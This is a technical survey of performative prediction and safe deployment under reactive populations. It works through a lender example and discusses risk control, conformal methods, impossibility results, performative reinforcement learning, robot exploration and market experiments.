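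### What each method must know

Both methods need advance information about the reaction, though of different kinds. Conformal Policy Control, from Prinster and colleagues, needs none, because its guarantee assumes that only the system's own actions change.

| Method | Needed in advance | Reactions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Performative Risk Control | A safe start and an upper bound on γ | Any reaction within the bound, including changes in outcomes |
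| Strategic conformal prediction | A list of possible manipulations and past data | Listed manipulations that leave outcomes unchanged |
| Conformal Policy Control | A safe policy and data from running it | None |

Performative Risk Control can cover a borrower who defaults because easy credit led her into debt, but strategic conformal prediction cannot, since it assumes that people change only the information the model sees. However, strategic conformal prediction protects against every manipulation on its list from the first deployment, without a series of small steps. It never becomes less cautious, because it doesn't learn which manipulations people actually use.

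Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that guaranteeing an average loss below a limit does not generally guarantee that a set of answers contains the true one. They add that sets built for the worst manipulation may be wider than necessary if people settle into milder behaviour, and they calibrate for that settled behaviour instead.

A designer could use a list of manipulations to help choose τ, by simulating how much each one would raise the loss as the rule loosens. The simulation would cover only the part of the reaction that comes from gaming. If half of the lender's coefficient of 0.06 came from gaming and half from borrowers taking on more debt, even a perfect list would give a τ of 0.03, and the lender's default rate would end up at 0.098.

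## How strong can the reaction be before no guarantee is possible?

A lender that knows how strongly borrowers can react can choose its guard to match, but some reactions might be too strong for any method. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that no amount of data is enough for one kind of guarantee if the sensitivity L can be 1 or more.

Their guarantee concerns conformal prediction, the method behind the sets of possible answers in the previous section. Suppose a lender wants its sets to be right 90% of the time. It has scores for 99 past borrowers and uses the 90th smallest as its cut-off. If the next borrower comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off. This works even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

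### Coverage at a stable model

A lender's model can change the population, so past borrowers may not resemble future ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro consider a lender that keeps retraining until its model is performatively stable. They want 90% coverage then, meaning its prediction sets contain the true answer for 90% of borrowers who have adjusted to the stable model.

Retraining usually stops a little short of the stable model. Suppose it stops at a distance of ε. The lender deploys the model it has, waits for borrowers to adjust, and calibrates its sets on fresh data from them. Under the paper's "transfer theorem", coverage among borrowers who have adjusted to the stable model is then at least

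90% − Lε.

The proof has two steps. First, the lender fixed its model before collecting the calibration data, so the ranking argument gives at least 90% coverage among borrowers who have adjusted to that model. Second, the two models differ by at most ε, so the probability of any event, including that a set contains the true answer, differs by at most Lε between the two populations. Coverage can therefore fall by at most Lε. With L = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, it is at least 88.5%.

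The first step works for any value of L, however strongly people react. A lender can have 90% coverage for the model it is running if it calibrates on people who have already adjusted to that model and does not change the model afterwards. L determines whether the lender can also find the stable model.

### Two markets that no lender can tell apart

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove the impossibility with two environments that look almost identical but have opposite stable points. Both can be described as lending markets in which all applicants look the same and the model is a single number, the forecast default rate. In both markets, forecasts are almost exactly self-fulfilling. If the lender forecasts 20%, about 20% of borrowers default, and if it forecasts 70%, about 70% do.

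The true default rate is slightly above the forecast in market A and slightly below it in market B. In one of the paper's simulations, the difference is 0.005 percentage points for a lender with 10,000 observations, which amounts to half a default per 10,000 borrowers.

Retraining sets the forecast to the latest default rate. The forecast gradually rises to a ceiling of 99.995% in market A and falls to a floor of 0.005% in market B. These are the only stable forecasts. The only informative set with 90% coverage is "default" at the ceiling and "repay" at the floor. To choose between them, the lender has to know which market it is in, but it cannot reliably detect a difference of half a default in 10,000 outcomes. The only set with 90% coverage in both markets is "default or repay", which is uninformative.

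With more data, the lender could eventually tell these two markets apart. But for any amount of data, there is another pair with a smaller difference that the lender could not tell apart. Unlike the proof by Mannor and colleagues, this proof doesn't need an opponent that changes the limit at will, because borrowers here respond to the same forecast in the same way every time.

In the simulation, a retraining algorithm failed in every run with 100 observations and in every run with 5,000 or more, almost always by returning both answers. It failed in about 74% of runs with 500 observations and 89% with 1,000. Mahrous and Di Pietro attribute these lower failure rates to larger differences being easier to detect, but the difference was largest with 100 observations, when the algorithm always failed. The simulation tested only one algorithm, so the impossibility claim depends on the proof.

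Accurate probabilities don't solve the problem. A 50% forecast is almost exactly right in both markets but rules out neither answer. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a learner can always make its forecast probabilities match observed frequencies across many subgroups, however people react. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that this is compatible with their result, because matching frequencies doesn't require ruling out any outcome.

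### What a weaker reaction costs

If L is below 1, the reaction magnifies errors by a limited amount. Suppose a lender overestimates the default rate by 1 percentage point. The higher forecast raises defaults by L points, which raises the next forecast and adds another L² points of defaults, and so on. Including the original error, the total is 1/(1 − L) points, or 2 points at L = 0.5 and 10 at L = 0.9.

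To keep the final error the same at L = 0.9, the lender must therefore estimate ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, for every method that gives informative sets, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − L)², apart from logarithmic factors. Their main algorithm achieves this rate when the loss is smooth and evenly curved. A more general algorithm may need data that grows as 1/(1 − L)³.

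The main algorithm first retrains for enough rounds to remove the influence of its starting point. It then retrains for the same number of rounds, averages the models from this second phase, deploys the average, and calibrates on fresh data. The last column of the table applies the paper's formula for the number of rounds to a lender with 10,000 outcomes in total.

| L | Data needed, main algorithm | Data needed, general algorithm | Deployments |
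|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 3 times | 17 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times | 29 |
| 0.7 | 11 times | 37 times | 53 |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 177 |

If borrowers take six months to adjust to each deployment, 29 deployments take more than 14 years and 177 take more than 88, so time may limit a lender more than data does.

In a simulation with L up to 0.7, the number of observations needed to get within 2 percentage points of the coverage target was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. This fitted formula gives about 200 observations with no reaction (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5. The first term quadruples between those two values, but the total grows only 2.6 times because the 97 does not depend on L.

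Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested the algorithm, with a target of 90% coverage, on a public credit dataset with simulated manipulation by applicants. A standard conformal method, calibrated on data from before the manipulation, fell well below 90% as manipulation increased. The new algorithm stayed close to 90% throughout, but its prediction intervals became much wider. The comparison does not show how much retraining contributed, because the new algorithm also had fresh calibration data. The first step of the proof implies that fresh data alone would give 90% coverage for whatever model the lender was running.

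*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies how many deployments are needed. In its example, a social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The method repeatedly narrows the range of candidate models and returns a mixture of them. If the loss is convex, the number of deployments it needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required accuracy, whatever the reaction.

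They also show that a lender can replace the mixture with a single model when γβ/m, the factor that determines whether retraining settles, is at most 1. Averaging the models in the mixture then gives an approximately stable model, and the work required does not grow as the factor approaches 1. Above 1, finding a single stable model becomes hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that some cases require exponentially many rounds of refitting.

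This is consistent with the impossibility at L = 1 because the two results concern different goals. Farina and Perdomo call a model approximately stable if refitting would barely reduce its loss. In markets A and B, nearly every forecast meets this standard. Mahrous and Di Pietro require coverage at the exact stable point, which may be far from where the lender stopped. A lender in market B that forecasts 99% and stays there is right to predict "default", even though endless retraining would bring its forecast down to almost zero.

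### What the impossibility does not rule out

The theorem covers all environments whose sensitivity is at most L, for any L of 1 or more. A method succeeds only if it works in all of them, so the theorem does not show that a particular population with a strong reaction is unmanageable.

The direction of the reaction can make the problem much easier. Suppose a higher forecast leads a bank to give its borrowers more help, so that the default rate is 0.9 − 1.2θ, where θ is the forecast. The stable forecast is about 41%. Retraining moves the forecast away from this value, because each round's error is 20% larger than the last. But a bank that knows that higher forecasts reduce defaults can find the stable forecast by trial. At a forecast of 50%, only 30% of borrowers default, so the stable forecast must be lower. At 25%, 60% default, so it must be higher. The bank can then keep halving the range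 between the two. The reaction also reduces the effect of measurement errors, since an error of 1 point in the default rate shifts the estimated stable forecast by less than half a point.

Whether L is below 1 also depends on the units of measurement. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example of a lending cut-off, credit scores ran from 0 to 1, and the earlier figures gave L = 0.3. If the scores ran from 0 to 100, the same borrowers would give L = 0.003. In markets A and B, the threshold of 1 makes sense because the forecast and the outcome are both probabilities. For other models, γβ/m is a better guide to whether retraining settles, because it does not depend on the units.

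Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend that an organisation facing an L of 1 or more rely less on its predictions when making decisions. For example, a bank could halve the difference in interest rates between applicants it considers risky and safe. Its forecasts would then have less effect on defaults, but the bank would also make less use of them.

### Why a guard can still keep each deployment safe

Performative Risk Control, the guard-term method from the previous section, only has to keep the next policy within the limit before and after people react to it, not find a stable model. Any finite bound on the reaction, however large, is enough for this guarantee.

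Take the lender with the stronger reaction, whose default rate is R(a′, a) = 0.10a + 0.12a′. With a guard coefficient of 0.12, it starts at 0 and looks for the loosest level that satisfies

0.10a + 0.12a ≤ 0.08.

The lender moves to a level of about 0.364. The default rate is 0.036 at first and rises to the limit of 0.08 as borrowers adjust. No looser level then passes the test, so the lender stops there.

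A stronger reaction leaves the lender with less room to relax its rule, even if it knows the reaction exactly.

| Reaction coefficient | Loosest safe level |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.500 |
| 0.12 | 0.364 |
| 1.20 | 0.062 |
| 12.00 | 0.007 |

The guarantee still depends on a known bound and a safe starting point. With too little data, the lender may end up where it started, approving nobody automatically. This is safe but useless, like giving a set that contains every possible answer. Mahrous and Di Pietro exclude the useless answer by definition, but the guard's safety guarantee allows it.

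With enough data, the lender also finishes close to its limit, even under a strong reaction, because it has the simpler problem of moving a single threshold and can stop at any point. Mahrous and Di Pietro also point out that the two methods define sensitivity differently. The guard needs a bound on changes in expected loss, while their theorem uses changes in the probability of any event.

### When each decision affects the next

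A driverless car or a recommendation service makes a series of decisions, each affecting the situations it faces later. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to such systems. It uses a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. The distinction between stable and optimal policies still applies.

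A video service can illustrate the example, which has only one state. Let θ be the share of documentaries among the service's recommendations. Viewers value each documentary at 0.5 − 0.2θ and each comedy at 0.5 + 0.2θ, because documentaries become tiresome and comedies become a welcome change. Recommending only comedies is stable, because both kinds are then worth 0.5 and the service has no reason to switch. Recommending documentaries a quarter of the time would raise the average value to 0.525. But retraining on data from that mix would move the service back toward comedies, because viewers would value comedies at 0.55 and documentaries at 0.45.

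Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment reacts smoothly and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, sensitivities of 0.01, and each step's reward counting 90% as much as the previous step's, the proof requires a penalty coefficient of about 2 million. If each step's reward is at most 1, the total reward cannot exceed 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy.

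Much smaller penalties worked in the experiments. A learner guided a figure across a small grid while other agents could override its choices. With a penalty coefficient of 1, retraining settled when the other agents responded gradually, but not when they responded abruptly.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy instead. Their method evaluates slightly altered policies after the environment has reacted to each one, and uses the differences to estimate which change would help. This accounts for the next policy's influence on its own environment, which retraining misses. They prove that the method gets close to an optimal policy with a reasonable amount of computation, provided that the environment reacts smoothly, every state is visited regularly, and the penalty for predictable behaviour is large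 compared with the reaction.

### Mixtures of policies can still be unstable

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that mixing policies does not remove these conditions, even though Farina and Perdomo showed that some mixture of models is stable under any reaction. He calls a mixture globally stable if no other policy would have done better in the environments that the mixture produced. Local stability is weaker and requires only that no small change to the policy would have helped.

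His counterexample can be pictured as a delivery robot that passes ten junctions, each with a left road and a right road. Thieves learn which side the robot's policy favours and wait there at every junction. When the robot takes a watched road, they rob it 20% of the time. The robot alternates between two policies that choose almost at random, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. It gets past each junction about 90% of the time, so it completes about 35% of its deliveries.

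Suppose the robot considers always turning left at one junction. The thieves are on the left for half its trips and on the right for the other half, so its average chance of getting past that junction is still 90%. Because no such small change helps, the mixture is locally stable. But always turning left at all ten junctions would look much better, because the robot would complete every trip when the thieves were on the right and 11% of trips when they were on the left, an average of about 55%. The mixture is therefore not globally stable. If the robot made this change, the thieves would all move to the left, and it would complete only 11% of its deliveries.

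Mandal proves that no mixture avoids this problem. With these numbers, some other policy always appears to improve the robot's chance of success by at least 6 percentage points. The difficulty arises because a different policy leads to different situations, and its apparent advantages can multiply from one step to the next. Models that make single predictions do not have this difficulty, because replacing the model would not change the data.

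Local stability is always achievable, even if the environment reacts abruptly. For global stability, Mandal assumes that the reaction can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range, and his algorithm then gets within a margin that can be large. For example, if the probabilities stay within 0.01 of a reference environment and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's, the proven margin is 9, while the highest possible total reward is 10.

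He also proves a lower bound on the margin proportional to the range of the reaction, and calls the margin unavoidable. But this bound applies only to learners with little data. With 20 possible actions and a range of 0.1, it covers at most 83 runs. The problem in the delivery example remains no matter how much data the learner has, but the margin it implies scales with the square of the range.

The results also assume that the environment reacts to the particular policy drawn for each run. In the example, this means the thieves know which of the two policies the robot is using. If they could observe only its overall pattern, the theory would have to describe their reaction differently.

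### Safety during learning is still missing

None of these three papers on performative reinforcement learning sets a safety limit that the learner must stay within. Mandal and colleagues' grid includes dangerous squares that carry a large penalty, but the learner may enter them any number of times while it learns. Chen and Huang's method has to test altered policies without first checking that they are safe. The locally stable delivery robot loses 65% of its cargo.

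Other methods do provide safety during learning, but in environments that don't react. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, never breaks its limit while learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the learner to know a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and notes that it is not enough for such a policy to exist. Neither these methods nor the work on performative reinforcement learning provides anytime safety when an environment reacts to a policy that makes decisions over many steps.

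The guard-term proof suggests one way to combine them. Let V(π′, π) be the expected total cost of policy π in an environment that has adjusted to π′. If the learner had a bound on how much this cost could rise when the environment reacts to a change from π′ to π, it could reserve that amount before switching. The argument used for the lender would then show that V(π, π) stays within the budget.

A useful bound would be hard to obtain because the effects of small reactions add up over many steps. If a reaction raises the chance of failure by only 0.1 percentage points at each step, the chance of at least one additional failure over 100 steps is about 10%. The learner would also have to estimate the risk of a new policy from data gathered under the old one, which may not include the situations where the new policy is dangerous. Its fallback policy would have to be safe in an environment that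 had already adjusted to the learner's earlier actions.

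## Can a system measure the reaction before relying on it?

To use a guard term, a system needs a bound on the reaction before it makes its first change. But it has to change something to measure the reaction, and that change can itself break the limit.

### What one deployment reveals about other policies

When the lender deploys a level and borrowers adjust to it, the lender can learn more than the default rate at that level. If it has records on the applicants it rejected, it can work out how many of the same people would have defaulted under any other level. Jagadeesan and colleagues base their algorithm on this. Data gathered at a′ give an estimate of R(a′, a) for every a. If a one-unit change in policy can change the expected loss by at most γ through people's reaction, the risk after adjustment, R(a, a), lies in the range

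R(a′, a) ± γ|a − a′|.

If the lender whose default rate is 0.10a + 0.06a′ and whose limit is 0.08 knows that γ is 0.06, it can conclude from data gathered at 0.4 that every level up to 0.5 is safe and every level above 0.8 is unsafe. If it had recorded only the default rate at 0.4, and knew that the rate after adjustment changes by at most 0.16 per unit, it could certify only the levels between 0.3 and 0.5 and rule out none. The advantage is greatest when the reaction is weak. If nobody reacts, a single deployment is enough to determine which levels are safe, apart from sampling error.

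The algorithm starts with every model as a candidate. In each phase it spreads a grid of test models over the remaining candidates, using a finer grid than in the phase before, and deploys the test models in random order. After each deployment it discards any candidate whose lowest possible risk is above a level that some other model is known to achieve. For a model with one parameter, the total excess loss over T deployments grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3), so the average excess loss shrinks towards zero.

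That bound limits a total but does not restrict individual deployments. The first grid covers all the candidates, so the lender might start near the loosest level, where the default rate settles at 0.16, twice the limit. The algorithm may even deploy a model already estimated to be poor, because the data will help estimate how nearby models perform.

A lender could make the method safe by deploying only levels whose highest possible risk is within the limit. This is the guard-term test, improved by letting the lender use data from all its earlier deployments, provided that borrowers respond to the same level in the same way each time. But the lender still needs γ at the start.

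### Estimating the reaction with test changes

If the reaction has a simple form, a system can estimate it along the way. Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, assume that the data shift in proportion to the policy:

data under policy θ = baseline data + Aθ,

where A is an unknown matrix. Their method first collects baseline data at θ = 0. In each later round it deploys the current policy θ and a slightly altered one, θ + u. The average difference between the two sets of data is Au, which improves the estimate of A. The method uses this estimate to predict how the loss will change once people have reacted, and moves the policy in the direction that lowers it. A penalty that rises after violations pushes the policy back towards the limit.

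One of their examples is an investor whose purchases affect its assets' returns. The investor's limits, such as a cap on the portfolio's variance, are formulas known in advance, and only the returns react to the purchases. A lender with a limit on defaults has a harder problem, because the quantity it must limit is unknown and changes with its policy.

Yan and Cao prove that both the regret and the total violation grow roughly as √T. In that total, rounds inside the limit offset rounds outside it. The total also leaves out the altered policies, although people experience those too. In simulations of up to a million rounds, the method came close to the best policy even when the reaction was strong, while a version that ignored the reaction settled on a worse policy.

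Small test changes are safer than large ones but give less precise estimates of the reaction. Suppose the lender wants to estimate its reaction coefficient of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.01. It can compare the default rates that a level of 0.4 would produce in two populations used to different levels. If one is used to 0.4 and the other to 0.5, the rates differ by only 0.006, and the lender needs about 125,000 borrowers from each. If they are used to 0 and 0.4, the rates differ by 0.024, and the lender needs only about 6,000 from each. But the lender needs a bound on the reaction before it can safely make the larger change.

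### Constraints that react

*Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows the constraint to depend on the decision. In its market example, a company's prices must cover its production costs, but the price of a product affects demand for it and therefore its production cost. At each step, the method moves the prices in the direction that raises revenue, then shifts them to the nearest prices that meet the constraint under current conditions.

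The paper reports that this method kept its decisions feasible throughout, whereas an older method broke the constraint in most steps of the market example and in the first 20 steps of a test using San Francisco parking data. However, these checks evaluated each new decision under the conditions produced by the previous one. In lending terms, they checked R(a′, a) against the limit, not R(a, a). The lender that recalibrated after every deployment would have passed the same check each time, although every odd-numbered deployment broke its limit once borrowers adjusted.

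If the method converges, it meets the real limit. When only the constraint reacts, the convergence proof requires the reaction to be less than a quarter as strong as the decision's direct effect, even for the most favourable objective. The lender's reaction is 60% as strong, so the proof does not cover it, although recalibration does converge in that example.

The proof also rules out small steps, because adjusting to a new permitted set can push the decision the wrong way if the set moves further than the decision does. Suppose the lender has a reaction coefficient of only 0.02 and would choose a level of 1 without a limit. With the most favourable objective, each step must cover at least 35% of the remaining distance to 1 before the lender applies the limit. With steps of 36%, the lender's third deployment would settle at a default rate of 0.082, which is slightly too high.

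*Performative Scenario Optimization* presents a method that needs no model of the reaction. The system samples cases from the current population and picks the best decision that satisfies the constraint in every sampled case. For a single threshold, 56 cases are enough to be 99% confident that at most 8% of that population would break the constraint. The guarantee applies to people who have adjusted to the old decision. Repeating the procedure leads to a decision that is also safe for people who have adjusted to it, but only if the reaction is weak enough for successive decisions to move closer together.

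The convergence proof also assumes that larger samples bring the choice closer to the best decision that meets the limit. This assumption fails for the lender, because a rule that allows no defaults in the sample becomes stricter as the sample grows, and the lender eventually approves almost nobody.

| Method | What the designer must know | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | A bound on the reaction | No limit during learning |
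| Yan and Cao | The limit as a formula, and that the reaction is linear | On average over many rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | The constraint's form, current conditions, and that the reaction is weak | At every step for the old population, and at the end for the new one |
| *Performative Scenario Optimization* | That the reaction is weak | With high probability for the old population, and in the long run for the new one |

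### Robots that probe people

A robot working near a person can measure some of that person's reactions within seconds. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) simulates a robot that learns how a person moves while a safety controller prevents collisions. Whenever the robot gets too close, the controller replaces the robot's intended movement with the most similar one that it predicts will be safe.

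They compared three strategies. An ordinary robot heads for its goal and learns from whatever happens. A risk-averse robot moves to keep its uncertainty low, and a risk-seeking robot enters situations where it is uncertain so that it can learn from them. When the robot did not know how the person would react to it, the safety controller intervened an average of 6.3 times in 100 steps for the ordinary robot, 0.9 times for the risk-averse one and 19.7 times for the risk-seeking one.

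The risk-averse robot soon predicted the person's movements accurately, but did worst in situations it had not encountered. It had moved away from the person and so learned little about its own influence. The risk-seeking robot learned the best model.

The safety controller kept the risk-seeking robot away from the person, which made the robot's model worse. This problem disappeared when Pandya and Liu made the simulated person respond from further away, because the robot could then observe reactions at a safe distance. In general, a system can explore safely if people react noticeably to changes that are too small to harm them.

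The simulated person followed a formula, moving towards a goal and away from the robot. The controller is designed to be safe with at least 99.7% probability, but only if the robot's estimate of its uncertainty is correct. A robot most needs to explore when it has misjudged how people react, but it may then have misjudged its uncertainty too.

### Planning for what the robot will learn

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes what a robot will learn in the future in the robot's safety calculation. In the main example, a driverless car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway, which can move much faster in one direction. The car becomes very slow if it prepares for both possibilities throughout the crossing, but it may crash if it relies on its best guess.

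The method calculates the car's safest action for each combination of physical positions and beliefs. It assumes that the person may try to cause a crash and may hide which type they are, but it ignores actions that are possible only for a type the car considers very unlikely. For example, with a 20% threshold, a car that gives the Segway a 10% probability does not prepare for a Segway's top speed at that moment, though it accounts for the possibility that the probability will rise again. The car may also move in a way that forces the person to reveal their type. In one simulation, the car turned left, the person's response showed that they were on foot, and the car passed safely in front of them.

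Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version in which they could solve the calculation almost exactly, with 1,000 simulated encounters for each method.

| The car prepares for | Failures if the assumption holds | Failures if it does not | Average time if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely type | 11.0% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| All types above the threshold, ignoring future learning | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
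| All types at all times | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| All types above the threshold, including future learning | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

The assumption therefore lets the car move faster without failures, but only while the assumption is true. The full version was too complex to solve exactly, so the researchers approximated it with reinforcement learning, which removes the guarantee. Against a simulated person trained to cause failures, the method failed in 5.7% of encounters when the assumption was true and 36.4% when it was false. When the assumption was false, the car that prepared for all types failed in 8.1% of encounters, but it failed or ran out of time in 84.4%. Against a person who was just walking to a destination, the method failed in 0.5% of encounters.

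The Deception Game covers people who mislead the robot during one encounter, but not drivers who change their habits over hundreds of them, because it fixes in advance which actions each type of person can take. People who learn how the robot forms its beliefs might also discover that they can surprise it, which would break that assumption more often than the designer expected.

### What a small trial can miss

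A company that wants to know how people will react to a new policy usually tries it on a few of them first. This works if the company waits long enough for them to react, and if each person reacts only to how the policy treats them, not to how it treats everyone.

Suppose the lender's borrowers respond to the average level of credit around them. Easier credit might raise the price of used cars, for instance, so that everybody borrows more to buy one. The lender tries a level a on a share s of applicants and keeps the rest at 0. Average exposure is then s·a, and the default rate in the trial is

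0.10a + 0.06·s·a.

In a 1% trial, the default rate stays at or below 0.08 up to a level of about 0.795. If the lender then applies that level to everyone, the default rate rises to 0.127.

| Share of applicants in the trial | Loosest level that passes | Default rate after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.795 | 0.127 |
| 10% | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.098 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.080 |

Neither more borrowers at the same 1% share nor a longer trial would help, because average exposure would still be almost zero.

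One solution is to run trials in separate towns, with a different share of applicants taking part in each. At a level of 0.4, the default rate would be 0.040 in a town where 1% of applicants take part and 0.052 in a town where half do. Extending the line through these two points to 100% gives 0.064, the correct figure. This works only if the towns don't influence each other and the reaction grows at a constant rate as the share increases.

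### Experiments that recover market-wide effects

If people influence each other through something measurable, such as a price, an experiment can estimate the effect of a full release without carrying one out. Wager and Xu develop this approach in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) for a marketplace that sets pay for suppliers such as drivers. Higher pay attracts more drivers, but each then gets fewer customers, so some leave. A platform that ignores this overestimates how many drivers a pay rise will attract.

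Suppose that a 1% rise in a driver's earnings leads her to offer 2% more hours, that the number of customers is fixed, and that they are shared equally. If the platform pays a few drivers 10% more per trip, they offer about 20% more hours. But if it pays everyone 10% more and total hours rise by x%, each driver gets about x% fewer customers per hour. The increase in hours therefore satisfies

x = 2(10 − x),

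which gives x ≈ 6.7%, a third of what the trial suggested.

The platform can reach this answer by randomly varying individual drivers' pay by small amounts. This shows how drivers respond to earnings but barely changes the total number of hours they work. The platform can then use what it knows about how the marketplace divides customers among drivers to calculate what would happen if everyone's pay changed. This works because drivers affect each other only through total capacity.

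*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) applies a similar idea to trials that affect a market price. Alongside the treatment, the experimenter gives each participant a small random price change. These changes average zero and are smaller in larger samples, so they have little effect on the market price. The experimenter can then estimate how people respond to prices, and use that to estimate how much of the treatment's effect comes through the market price.

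These experiments suit safe exploration because they disturb people very little. But they measure responses close to current conditions, so a lender moving from 0 to 0.4 would have to extrapolate. They also work only when the channel is known. The lender can measure each link if easy credit increases defaults by raising car prices, but if it does so by making debt seem normal, there may be no price to vary and no formula for adding up the effects.

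### Phased release and delayed reactions

A company can also extend a policy to more people in phases. If the lender expanded its level of 0.795 from 1% of applicants to 10% and waited, the default rate would settle at 0.084. This is a small breach, and the lender could stop before the rate reached 0.127. If the lender could measure the small rise between the first two phases, it could also predict the result of a full release.

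The lender can learn this only if it gives borrowers time to react. Suppose it raises the level for everyone from 0 to 0.4, and each month borrowers' habits move a quarter of the remaining way towards the new level. The lender uses a guard coefficient of 0.10, which is more than enough once borrowers have fully adjusted. The table shows what happens if it chooses its next level before then.

| Wait before the next change | Default rate the lender sees | Next level | Default rate that level leads to |
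|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.046 | 0.570 | 0.091 |
| 3 months | 0.054 | 0.531 | 0.085 |
| 6 months | 0.060 | 0.501 | 0.080 |
| 12 months | 0.063 | 0.484 | 0.077 |

The lender has to wait seven months to be safe, because the guard does not cover the remaining reaction to the last change.

The lender could instead forecast the rest of the reaction. The default rates after one, two and three months are 0.0460, 0.0505 and 0.0539, and each increase is three quarters of the one before. If that pattern continues, the rate will settle at 0.064. But the forecast depends on differences of a few thousandths, and it would miss any reaction that had not yet begun. Some borrowers may struggle to repay only after two years of easy credit. In the Waymo case, the regulator's main response came a year after the first public freeway rides.

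A more cautious lender could assume that borrowers have not yet begun to react to the last change, and leave room for their reactions to both that change and the next one. With a reaction coefficient of 0.06, it would choose the loosest level a at which the measured rate plus 0.06a is within the limit. After one month it would choose a level of about 0.46, where the default rate settles at 0.074. This lender could move sooner, but it would need to know the coefficient.

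### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Conformal Policy Control, from Prinster and colleagues, offers a different way to explore. The system has a safe policy with data from running it, and a new policy that promises better results but may be unsafe. The method creates a compromise between them. It gives each action a probability proportional to

min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability).

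If the safe policy takes an action 2% of the time, the new one takes it 20% of the time, and β is 3, the compromise caps the action at 6%. If no other action hits its cap, rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 raises this to 7%. A larger β lets the system move further from the safe policy toward the new one.

To choose β, the method starts with a small value and increases it. At each value, it estimates the average loss by reweighting the safe policy's data, giving more weight to actions the compromise would take more often. It adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, to allow for the unknown next case. It stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds the limit α. Starting with small values matters because the loss may not rise steadily with β, and a bold policy might look safe by chance.

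Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one data point were replaced. With a limit of 0.08, a worst loss of 1 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.089. This is an average over possible datasets and cases, so it does not guarantee that a particular choice of β is safe. The theorem also uses exact weights, which are impractical to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

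In one experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training data and had to keep the share that broke an artificial constraint below 20%. The method met this limit on three datasets, covering a robot arm, aircraft noise and healthcare use, and in some cases its predictions were better than those of an unrestricted learner. In a second experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of a molecular design problem. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals eventually became infeasible. Limiting the infeasible share to somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than setting no limit, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A failure in these tests was a wasted evaluation, and nothing in them could adapt to the policy.

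Prinster and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a stationary environment, and say recalibration may be necessary if the mix of cases shifts. The lender example shows what happens when people react. Let a now be the share of applicants to whom the lender applies its loosest rule, with the default rate still 0.10a + 0.06a′. The safe policy uses a = 0.1, and borrowers have adjusted to it. Reweighting data from that policy gives an estimated default rate of 0.10a + 0.006, so without sampling error the method would allow a to rise to 0.74. The estimate is correct for borrowers' current behavior, but once they adjust to the new policy, the default rate reaches 0.118.

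Monitoring would detect the change only after it had begun, and recalibration could cause another. The method already controls how far the policy moves, so the lender could instead allow for the reaction in the test that chooses β. If the lender added 0.06(a − 0.1) to the estimated default rate, it would stop at a = 0.5, the real boundary. This version would need a bound on the reaction before the first deployment, and Prinster and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for it.
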